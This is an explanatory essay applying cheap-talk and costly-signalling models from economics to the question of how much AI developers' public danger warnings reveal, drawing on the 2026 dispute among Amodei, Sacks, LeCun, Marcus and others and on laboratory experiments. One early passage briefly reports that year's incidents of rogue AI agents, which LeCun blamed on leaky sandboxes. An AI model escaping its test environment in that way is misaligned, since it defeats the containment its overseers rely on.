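# When an Interested Party's Warnings Carry Information: Cheap Talk, Costly Signals and AI Developers' Danger Claims

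## The dispute over developers' warnings and the tools for judging it

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, regularly warn that their own products are dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind have all called for rules to keep future systems under human control. The same companies sell these systems, compete with one another and raise money from investors, so they may gain or lose a good deal by being believed. Economists have studied for decades what a listener can learn from a speaker with a stake in the outcome, such as a broker who recommends shares, a seller who describes their own goods or an expert who advises for a fee. If one accepts the assumptions, their models give exact answers about how much an interested party's words should change a listener's beliefs.

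### The positions in 2026

AI developers intensified their warnings in the second half of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI systems may take over the building of their successors. The same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. No new law had passed in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

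David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his science and technology council, has been the most persistent critic. In May 2025, as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts, he accused Amodei of picking the most sensational version of each legitimate concern. By October 2025 he was calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when firms bend public rules to their own advantage. Sacks accepted loss of control and mass unemployment as legitimate worries but objected that Anthropic had inflated them beyond the evidence. In September 2026 he added that a company that wants to slow down needs no permission from Washington, a jab that Bolt (2026) repeated with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

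Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has made two accusations against Amodei that are hard to reconcile. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded". *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blamed the year's incidents of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes (badly sealed test environments). Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, but on 22 November LeCun wrote that Amodei had hyped the dangers ever since GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, in order to get open models outlawed and stay in control himself. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* presented that post alongside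 Amodei's statement of July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. LeCun also has a stake in the dispute, since he now runs his own AI company.

Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, thought the companies were addressing investors. When Daily Sabah quoted him in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. He saw talk of a slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to soothe a public that had turned against AI. Stop AI activists, who criticize the companies from the opposite side of the debate, dismissed the same pledges as empty words.

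The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) made the fullest defence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which pointed out that experts outside the companies worry too. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander gives no separate figure for company staff, so his statement that outsiders are "just as concerned" goes further than his evidence, but the survey does show that the worry is common outside the companies. He also showed that some leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, and in 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke on a podcast about his fear of an arms race among developers.

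Alexander adds that the warnings would be incredibly dumb as corporate plots. Alex Kantrowitz made the business case for this view in September in his newsletter, Big Technology. He argued that alarm invites hearings and data-centre pauses just when both companies need fast growth to justify their valuations, and that if it is a marketing attempt, it is a massive failure. He does not believe the doom figures themselves, which he calls guesswork with a percentage attached.

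Other writers side with neither camp. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that the concern had not been strong enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. The IPO has since taken place at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to a hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Evan Greer, director of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, argued more bluntly in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the public cannot trust the executives but that the technology is still dangerous.

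### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

A developer has an upward bias if it wants others to act as if the danger were greater than it knows it to be, and a downward bias if it wants them to act as if the danger were smaller. Marcus, Sacks and the LeCun of November all allege an upward bias. Several mechanisms could produce one:

- A warning can advertise capability. If AI can wipe out civilisation it can surely handle some work emails, as the communication scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, put it. One announcement can do both jobs. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which is a danger and a feat at once. Admitting a weakness can also make a speaker more persuasive. The columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday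 hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, traces that finding to studies from the 1940s and suspects it at work in cases such as Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from general release.
- Rules can burden rivals more than they burden the company that asks for them. Sacks's argument is about fixed costs. Suppose an audit costs $10 million. That is well under a tenth of one percent of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, and it would sink a start-up with yearly sales of $5 million. Amodei answers that the laws he supports exempt small firms, and Lawfare notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their duties at $500 million or more in annual revenue. Start-ups reply that the burden reaches them anyway.
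- Talk of distant catastrophe can draw attention from present harms. Legislators have limited time, and a hearing about extinction is not a hearing about surveillance or lost jobs. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says that the real danger is already here. Sceptics in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) make the same complaint.
- A name for caution helps with hiring. The evidence here comes from Amodei himself, who writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.

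Against these stand the reasons to say less than one knows:

- Liability. In its prospectus, the document that a company must file before it first sells shares, Anthropic conceded that people could sue it over harm from its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. It also told investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A plaintiff would be glad of a public statement that the company knew of the danger beforehand.
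- Regulation that lands on the speaker. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks. A government that believes a warning may well start with the company that gave it.
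- Lost customers. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it told investors that the resulting fight could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. That fight was over terms of use, so it is only indirect evidence of what a danger warning would cost.
- Delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company's precautions woefully inadequate, replied that it sometimes accepts such costs and sometimes does not.

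Individuals inside a company face different incentives. Kantrowitz notes that employees who speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Alexander cites opposite cases, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, risking the loss of $2 million in shares.

Nobody has added all this up, and people who look at the same evidence disagree even about the direction of the bias. The best example is Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, in which the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts its risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Someone who suspects hype could cite all this, but Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded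 that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about risks to everyone else. A prospectus is hard to use as evidence for either side. Companies about to go public commonly list a great many risks, as the IPO scholar Jay Ritter told CBS News, and investors find it harder to sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Fear of lawsuits therefore lengthens the list of risks in a prospectus, though it would shorten the list in a sales brochure.

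### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

A motive to warn does not by itself make a warning worthless, and a little probability theory is enough to see why. Call the party that knows something and speaks the sender, here a developer. The party that listens and acts is the receiver: a regulator, a rival or the public. The fact that the sender knows better than the receiver is the state, here how dangerous a system is. Developers rarely know this exactly, but they see their own test results first. To keep the arithmetic short, let the state take two values only, dangerous (D) and not dangerous. The receiver begins with some probability of danger, the prior, and ends with another after hearing the message, the posterior. If W means that the developer warns, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

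P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) / [ P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D) ]

Here P(W | D) is the probability that the developer warns if the danger is real, and P(W | not D) is the probability that it warns if there is none.

Suppose a receiver starts with a 10 percent estimate that a system is dangerous. A developer with a dangerous system warns with probability 0.9, and a developer with a safe one warns with probability 0.3, because alarm helps sales or hurts competitors. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of those come with a warning. Of the 900 safe systems, 270 also come with a warning. The receiver hears 360 warnings, of which 90 are true, so the posterior is 90/360, or 25 percent. Although three in four warnings are false, a warning should still more than double the receiver's estimate of the danger.

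The same calculation is quicker in odds. Prior odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 0.9/0.3 = 3, give 3 to 9, which is again 25 percent. The multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the message is if the danger is real than if it is not. A receiver who starts at 1 percent and hears this warning should move to about 3 percent, and one who starts at 50 percent should move to 75 percent. Sacks and Alexander could therefore agree on the ratio and still disagree widely about how likely the danger is.

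The profit motive raises the 0.3, the probability that a developer with a safe system warns anyway. If that probability rises to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the posterior to about 14 percent. At 0.9 the ratio is 1, and the warning carries no information. The pattern in which messages are unrelated to the state and receivers ignore them is called babbling. A profit motive is therefore not enough to support the critics' case, which also requires that the developer would have warned about as readily had the system been safe. Reluctance to warn can make a warning more informative. If a developer fears regulators so much that it warns with probability 0.5 when the danger is real and only 0.05 when it is not, the ratio is 10, and one warning raises the receiver's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

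Silence also carries information, because a warning can raise the receiver's estimate of danger only if its absence lowers it. In the first example, 640 of the 1,000 systems come without a warning and 10 of those are dangerous, so a receiver who hears no warning should lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent.

Nobody has measured the 0.9 or the 0.3 for any real developer, and both depend on what the sender gains by being believed. If regulators took every warning at face value, more developers with safe systems would gain by warning, the 0.3 would rise, and regulators would then have reason to believe warnings less. Economists look for the point where this adjustment stops, called an equilibrium, at which neither side gains by changing how it speaks or responds, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule. The example can be an equilibrium if, say, three in ten developers with safe systems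 profit from alarm and one in ten developers with dangerous systems fears lawsuits enough to keep quiet. The numbers then hold as long as each developer prefers its own message, knowing that receivers will put the probability of danger at 25 percent after a warning and 1.6 percent after silence.

The public argument tends to confuse three properties of a warning. A warning is sincere if the sender believes it, informative if the sender is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not, and true if the system is dangerous.

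In October, LeCun called Amodei deluded, which implies that Amodei's warnings are sincere but uninformative. If someone would be frightened by any AI system, his warning about a particular one gives listeners no information about it, even if he is honest. An insincere warning can still be quite informative if a cynical company raises the alarm only when it has a frightening test result to show, because journalists would otherwise laugh at it.

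Alexander's evidence divides in the same way. The survey of researchers is evidence about whether the claim is true, so it belongs in the prior, which it may well raise above 10 percent. The 2013 debate is good evidence that Amodei means what he says about AI in general. It gives less support to a warning about a particular model in 2026, since someone who has given the same warning for thirteen years might have given it about a harmless model too. Kantrowitz's point about lost revenue is relevant to the ratio. But a cost that discourages warnings equally whether the system is dangerous or safe may leave the ratio unchanged. The cost raises the ratio if it weighs more heavily on a developer whose system is safe, and economists call an action with such a cost a costly signal.

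## What a sender with a known bias can still reveal

Many warnings are what economists call cheap talk. When an executive calls a system dangerous in an interview, the statement is free to make, the audience cannot check it, and it does not commit the company to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the source of the standard model of cheap talk, examines how much an expert can tell a decision maker when the two want somewhat different things. It shows that the expert can often convey quite a lot, but only in broad categories.

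### The model

Let the state t be a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the gravest danger), and let the receiver think every value in between equally likely. The sender observes t and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action y on the same scale, such as how strict the rules should be. The receiver loses (y − t)², so it wants the action to match the state. The sender loses (y − t − b)², where b is its bias, which everyone knows. An upward bias (b > 0) means that, at every level of danger, the sender wants rules stricter by b than the receiver would choose if it knew t. The message is cheap talk because it appears in neither formula.

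In the model, sender and receiver agree that more danger calls for stricter rules and disagree only about how strict. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts this with a firm asking a job applicant whether he is a good worker. Every applicant says yes, so the firm learns nothing. A developer that wanted as much alarm as possible, however safe its system was, would be like the applicant, and its warnings would carry no information. Kantrowitz argues that alarm brings hearings and data-centre pauses, which is a reason to think that developers want only a limited amount of it and are closer to the sender in the model.

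A developer who sincerely thinks regulators are too relaxed can have the same b as one who wants rules that will drive its rivals out of business, so b does not measure dishonesty. The lecturer's example is an adviser who favours military intervention and tells the president that the conflict is really serious, without saying that he is an interventionist. The president has the same problem interpreting this advice whether or not the adviser's motives are noble.

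### Why exact reports fail and categories survive

Suppose receivers believed exact reports. With b = 0.05, a developer whose system is at 0.40 wants an action of 0.45, so it reports 0.45. Receivers who understand this will subtract 0.05 from every report, but then the developer does better by reporting 0.50. The developer can offset any such discount by adding the same amount to its report. If the state can take any value on the scale, there is no equilibrium in which the sender reports it exactly, however small the bias.

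If receivers listen only for "low" or "high", the sender can no longer exaggerate a little. It can only exaggerate by a whole category, and it stays honest because that may push the receiver further than the sender wants.

To see where the line between two categories must fall, take any two neighbouring intervals, one from p to q and one from q to r. A receiver who learns only that the state is in an interval does best by choosing its midpoint, so the two actions are (p + q)/2 and (q + r)/2. Below q the sender must prefer the lower action and above q the higher one, so at q itself it must be indifferent. Its ideal action there is q + b, and since its loss depends only on distance, q + b must be halfway between the two actions:

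q + b = ½ × [ (p + q)/2 + (q + r)/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

r − q = (q − p) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the two were equally wide, a sender at the boundary q would always choose the higher message, because it wants an action slightly above q. Widening the upper interval moves its midpoint farther from q, which makes the higher message less attractive. An extra width of 4b raises that midpoint by 2b and the average of the two midpoints by b, which is just enough to offset the bias.

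The same rule limits the number of intervals. If the lowest has width w, the next has w + 4b, then w + 8b, and so on. With N intervals the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

The sender can divide the scale into two intervals only if the bias b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. The sender can reveal nothing if b is 1/4 or more. A bias of 1/4 is a large disagreement, since the sender wants the action shifted by a quarter of the scale, but communication is already poor at smaller biases. At b = 0.2, the sender can reveal only whether the state is in the lowest tenth of the scale.

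When b = 0.05, three intervals are possible, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1. Four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2, which is above 1. The lowest interval has width (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the others have widths of 0.333 and 0.533. The cut-offs are therefore 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver's three actions are 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. A developer at 0.45 wants an action of 0.50, but it would not gain by exaggerating. If it tells the truth and says "moderate", it gets 0.300, which is 0.200 too low. If it says "grave", it gets 0.733, which is 0.233 too high, so it says "moderate".

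The natural measure of how much the receiver has learned is the variance that remains, which is the average squared error of its best guess. With no message it is 1/12, or 0.0833. With the three messages it falls to 0.0159, a reduction of about four fifths. The sender's average loss is larger than the receiver's by b², for a total of 0.0184. The sender would lose only 0.0025 if it could tell the exact truth and be believed. The receiver's doubts therefore hurt the biased sender too, but nothing it says can remove them.

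Under general conditions every equilibrium of the model has this interval form. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof. There is usually more than one equilibrium. With b = 0.05 there is also one with two intervals, which leaves a variance of 0.0233, and one in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show that before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. This is a good reason to expect people to settle on it, but not a guarantee. The choice of words does not matter, and Dean (2017) remarks in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that the sender could use the names of football teams.

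A precise-sounding claim therefore deserves no more weight than a vague one. If a developer with a known upward bias puts the danger at 0.71, the listener learns only that the true level is somewhere in the top category, because the developer would have given the same figure if the true level were 0.50.

### The vaguest category

An upward bias makes the gravest category the widest. A downward bias does the opposite. Dean works through this mirror case, in which the receiver wants a higher action than the sender does, and there each interval is narrower than the one below it. With a bias of the same size in each direction, the categories look like this:

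| Message | Upward bias of 0.05: states covered | Receiver's action | Downward bias of 0.05: states covered | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Moderate | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| Grave | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

The direction of a sender's bias makes a large difference to the likelihood ratio. If a system counts as catastrophic when its state is above 0.9, the prior probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. When a sender with an upward bias says "grave", that probability rises to 0.1/0.533, or about 19 percent, and the likelihood ratio is about 2. When a sender with a downward bias says it, the probability rises to 75 percent, and the ratio is 27. The reverse holds for "mild", which is more precise when it comes from the sender with an upward bias.

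These figures assume that all states are equally likely. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) derives an approximation for other distributions when the bias is small. If high states are rarer than low ones, which seems more natural for catastrophic danger, an upward bias makes the top of the scale even vaguer, because the receiver leans towards the lower end of each interval and the gap between what the two sides want grows. If high states are more common, the effects of the bias and the distribution can roughly cancel, so that the sender describes all states with similar precision.

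Dilmé also found that communication can get worse when the two sides' interests move closer in only some states of the world, although it improves when they move closer by the same amount in every state. His example is a central bank that replaces its governor with one who is just as hawkish about high inflation but more lenient about low inflation. The new governor may communicate worse than the old one, which can leave everyone worse off.

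### Danger levels in safety frameworks

Several developers publish safety frameworks that sort systems into a few danger levels, with names like "high" and "critical", and attach precautions to each. These levels could be read as the intervals of the model, and economists have explained other coarse scales in this way. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), cites Goel and Thakor's cheap-talk account of why credit ratings have so few grades.

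Danger levels would be coarse even if developers had no bias. A company either switches a precaution on or leaves it off, its tests cannot distinguish a danger score of 0.61 from one of 0.64, and its staff need rules they can remember. Announcing a level is also not quite cheap talk, since the level obliges the developer to act. The small number of levels is therefore very weak evidence that developers are slanting their reports.

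The model is more useful for thinking about how developers apply the levels once they exist. Suppose a framework divides the scale into equal thirds, the developer alone decides where its system belongs, and the developer's bias is 0.05 upward. Regulators at first take the levels literally and respond with the midpoints 0.167, 0.500 and 0.833. A developer with a system at 0.30 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.500 than to 0.167, so it reports the middle level. For the same reason, developers report every system between 0.283 and 0.333, or between 0.617 and 0.667, one level too high. Regulators who notice will treat each level as somewhat milder than its definition, which gives more developers a reason to move up. If both sides keep adjusting, the boundaries in use drift down to 0.133 and 0.467, while the written boundaries stay at one third and two thirds.

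A developer with a downward bias would push the boundaries the other way, so that the mildest level covered more than half the scale. An announcement from such a developer that a system had reached the top level would be strong evidence of danger. Outside evaluators and pass marks that leave no room for judgement can stop the drift in either direction. The drift is also smaller or absent if danger comes in well-separated steps. If a system either can or cannot do a particular harmful thing, and the response to "can" is far stricter than the response to "cannot", a developer with a slight bias has no intermediate claim to make and will not want to make the extreme one.

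### What people do in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot observe the state or the bias directly, so the direct tests of the model are experiments. The first, *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995), used four states and four actions, and randomly matched four senders with four receivers over twelve rounds. Senders disclosed more and receivers chose better actions when their interests were closer, as the theory predicts. The detailed predictions did less well. Blume and colleagues report that several equilibria fitted the data at low levels of conflict, and none did at higher levels.

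Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper that became the journal article Cai and Wang (2006), designed a sharper test. They recruited students, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent a number to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the secret number, and senders earned most when it exceeded the number by d. Everyone knew d, and no two students met more than once. In the main sessions the researchers compared four values of d. For each they calculated how closely messages and actions would follow the truth in the most informative equilibrium, as a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means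 none:

| Bias d | Rounds observed | Secret number and message: predicted | Found | Message and action: predicted | Found | Secret number and action: predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

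All the correlations fall as the bias grows, as the theory's central prediction says they should. But except where the bias is smallest, senders told more of the truth than the theory predicts, and receivers trusted them more. Experimenters call this overcommunication. It is most obvious at d = 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, so every correlation should be zero.

At d = 4, senders claimed "9" in 332 of the 580 rounds, and the secret number was 9 in 93 of those. That is 28 percent, against 19 percent over all rounds, so the claim was inflated but still informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Senders claimed "1" only 31 times, but that claim went against their interest and was much stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 6. Receivers discounted the high claims, but not enough. After "9" the average secret number was 6.0, and receivers on average chose 6.6. After "7" the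 averages were 4.1 and 4.8.

At d = 4, this trust lowered receivers' earnings to 65.8 points a round, below the 71.6 they would have expected from ignoring every message and always choosing 5, while senders earned 36.9 instead of 29.5. In two further sessions, with milder penalties for a wrong action, receivers did about as well as the babbling prediction. So in these experiments receivers never gained much from the extra truth at d = 4, because they did not interpret it well enough.

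Cai and Wang found that their results were better explained by people reasoning only a few steps ahead than by inexperience or deference to an expert. Playing 31 rounds at d = 4 brought the students no closer to equilibrium, and the results hardly changed when the researchers made senders less expert by giving them a signal that was sometimes wrong. Some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them. Other senders exploit the believers, and other receivers see through the exploiters. The researchers could place about three quarters of the students in one of these types. Lafky, Lai and Lim ran an experiment to compare how much this explanation accounts for with how much is due to people disliking lying and giving up some money to avoid it. The distinction matters for companies because a corporate communications department may have a weaker distaste for lying than a student, and it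 has more time to think ahead.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the five-number game with students in Taiwan and again found overcommunication, though play in a simpler three-number game came closer to equilibrium. Blume and colleagues describe a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which sellers could make any claim about an asset's quality. Buyers were gullible and often bid too much, although in theory they should have ignored the claims.

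Senders may reveal more when they have to send a number, because they may find it hard to be vague and fall back on the true number plus a bit. Minozzi and Woon (2025) tested this in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* with 74 subjects, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Half of the groups sent numbers with a slider, and the other half typed whatever they liked. The secret number ran from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted the action to be higher by 40 in half of the rounds and by 80 in the rest. These biases are 0.2 and 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, so in theory the sender can convey one weak distinction in the first case and nothing in the second.

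The researchers expected free text to bring people's behavior closer to the theory, but it moved it further away. The correlation between the secret number and the action was 0.47 with the slider and 0.64 with text. Senders got most of the extra earnings from text. In both formats, a smaller bias still meant better information. However, Minozzi and Woon conclude that 25 years of such experiments offer little to no support for the prediction that people sort states into intervals.

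The evidence therefore supports the model's general lesson more than its exact numbers. A regulator can expect a developer with a smaller known bias to be more informative, but should not expect real warnings to fall into categories with cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467. The experiments also suggest that a strongly biased speaker's warning carries some information and that an ordinary listener will still tend to overrate it. They are a poor guide to how much information a warning carries when a company has billions at stake, because the participants were students playing against strangers for ten to thirty dollars.

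### The assumptions behind the limit

The limit of 1/4 depends on several simplifications. The model treats danger as a single number, but a developer may be frank about one danger and evasive about another. The sender and receiver also meet only once and exchange only one message. A developer who must warn again next year has a reputation to think about, and even a single meeting can convey more information if the two sides talk for longer. Blume and colleagues describe work by Krishna and Morgan showing that two rounds of conversation can do as well as any mediator when the bias is below 1/8.

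Crawford and Sobel also assume that the sender already has its information. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) drops this assumption and lets the sender decide what to learn before speaking, when learning takes money or effort. A doctor makes this kind of choice when ordering tests, as does a lobbyist when studying a regulation. AI developers likewise decide how thoroughly to test their own systems, so a vague warning may come from a developer that knows more than it wants to tell or from one that never did the testing to find out.

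The assumption that everybody knows the sender's bias fits the dispute over AI warnings worst. Marcus thinks developers exaggerate to please investors, while Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as playing the danger down. In the example above, a regulator who cannot tell which of them is right does not know whether the word "grave" should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 19 percent or to 75 percent.

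## When receivers do not know which way the sender is biased

A regulator in this position can still learn from a warning if it can roughly estimate how likely it is to face each kind of developer. Suppose for now that developers have fixed habits, and that out of every 100, 50 warn only when the danger is real, 30 always warn and 20 never do. With a 10 percent prior, 100 out of 1,000 systems are dangerous. Developers warn about 80 of those and about 270 of the 900 safe ones, so the posterior after a warning is 80/350, or 22.9 percent. Of the 650 systems without a warning, 20 are dangerous, so silence lowers the estimate to 3.1 percent.

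Let h be the share of developers who warn only when the danger is real, a the share who always warn and n the share who never do. The likelihood ratio of a warning is

(h + a)/a = 1 + h/a

and the likelihood ratio of silence is n/(h + n). Developers who never warn do not appear in the first formula, and developers who always warn do not appear in the second. Adding 50 developers of either kind to the original 100 has these effects:

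| Warn only when danger is real | Always warn | Never warn | Probability of danger after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 22.9% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 80 | 20 | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| 50 | 30 | 70 | 22.9% | 6.1% |

Alarmists therefore make warnings less informative without affecting how informative silence is, and developers who never warn do the reverse. Sacks suspects developers of hype, while Mowshowitz suspects Anthropic of playing the danger down. A regulator who thinks both are partly right should still raise its estimate of the danger after a warning, as long as some developers warn selectively.

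A warning also changes what the regulator should think of the speaker. Developers who always warn gave 300 of the 350 warnings, so hearing a warning raises the probability that the speaker is one of them from 30 percent to 86 percent. A developer that wants to look unbiased may therefore hold back a true warning.

### When senders adapt to suspicion

Real developers would change their habits once they saw how regulators responded. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, modelled this kind of adjustment using financial analysts who rate companies' shares. Some analysts want investors to know the truth, others want investors to think better of a share than it deserves, and investors cannot tell which kind they are listening to. They found that any doubt about an analyst's incentives, however small, prevents analysts from revealing everything they know.

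Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 1, one developer in four has an upward bias of 0.05 and the others have none. If regulators took exact reports at face value, a biased developer at 0.40 would report 0.45. Regulators who hear 0.45 should therefore respond with 0.4375, because there is a one in four chance that the true level is 0.40. But then an aligned developer whose system is at 0.45 gets a response that is too mild, so it does better by reporting a higher number. Aligned developers have to inflate their reports to be understood, and exact reporting breaks down, as it does when everyone knows that the sender is biased. Morgan and Stocken show that rating categories like brokers' "buy", "hold" and "sell" emerge as equilibria without anyone imposing them.

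They also found that, because the suspected bias is towards optimism, an aligned analyst can under certain conditions credibly convey bad news, but never good news. For AI, suppose the biased quarter of developers always want the strictest response available. In one equilibrium, aligned developers report the exact level of danger up to 0.667 and say only "grave" above that, while biased developers always say "grave". Half of the developers who say "grave" are aligned, with systems in the top third of the scale, where the average is 0.833. The other half are biased, with systems anywhere on the scale, where the average is 0.5. The best response is midway between, at 0.667, and no developer can do better by changing its message.

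If q is the share of biased developers, the cut-off is 1/(1 + √q). If one developer in a hundred is biased in this way, the cut-off is 0.909, so an honest developer with a system at 0.99 cannot get a response stricter than that.

If regulators suspect exaggeration, they should therefore believe reassurances in full and discount the gravest warnings. If they suspect concealment, they should do the reverse. Suppose that a quarter of developers want as little alarm as possible. Aligned developers can then report any level above 0.333 exactly, but can only call lower levels "mild", as biased developers always do. Regulators respond to a warning of 0.95 with rules set at 0.95. An aligned developer with a harmless system still gets rules set at 0.333, because regulators cannot rule out that it is hiding a danger.

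This equilibrium requires the biased developers to have a very large bias, at least as large as the cut-off. Blanes i Vidal (2003), in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts*, objected that it therefore applies to very few real cases, and to none when the scale has no lowest point. In his own model, some analysts report the truth and others exaggerate. An investor who hears a forecast averages two readings, the literal one and one that corrects for exaggeration, weighting each by how likely it is. Spectacular profits are rare, so a spectacular forecast is more likely to come from an analyst exaggerating good profits than from one truthfully reporting spectacular ones. Investors should therefore respond less and less to each additional bit of good news, and beyond some point not at all. If catastrophic danger is also rare, receivers should discount a suspected exaggerator's most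 extreme warnings the most.

Blanes i Vidal tested this with a large database of earnings forecasts. When an analyst forecast earnings 10 cents above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it on average, but when the forecast was 10 cents below, they were 13 cents below. Share prices rose by 0.15 percent on the day of the good forecast and fell by 0.7 percent on the day of the bad one. The market reacted about five times as strongly to the bad forecast, which was about six times as informative, and this is close to how a careful listener should respond. The good forecast raised the price by 0.27 percent when the analyst had no record of over-optimism, and did not move it when the analyst had usually been too optimistic.

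### Statements against interest

A listener should give more weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's suspected interest. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Calvert (1985) used this idea to show that a decision maker who already leans towards one option can sometimes learn more from an adviser who shares that leaning than from a neutral one. The adviser will usually recommend the option they both prefer, which changes nothing. But if the adviser recommends the other option, the decision maker has a strong reason to switch.

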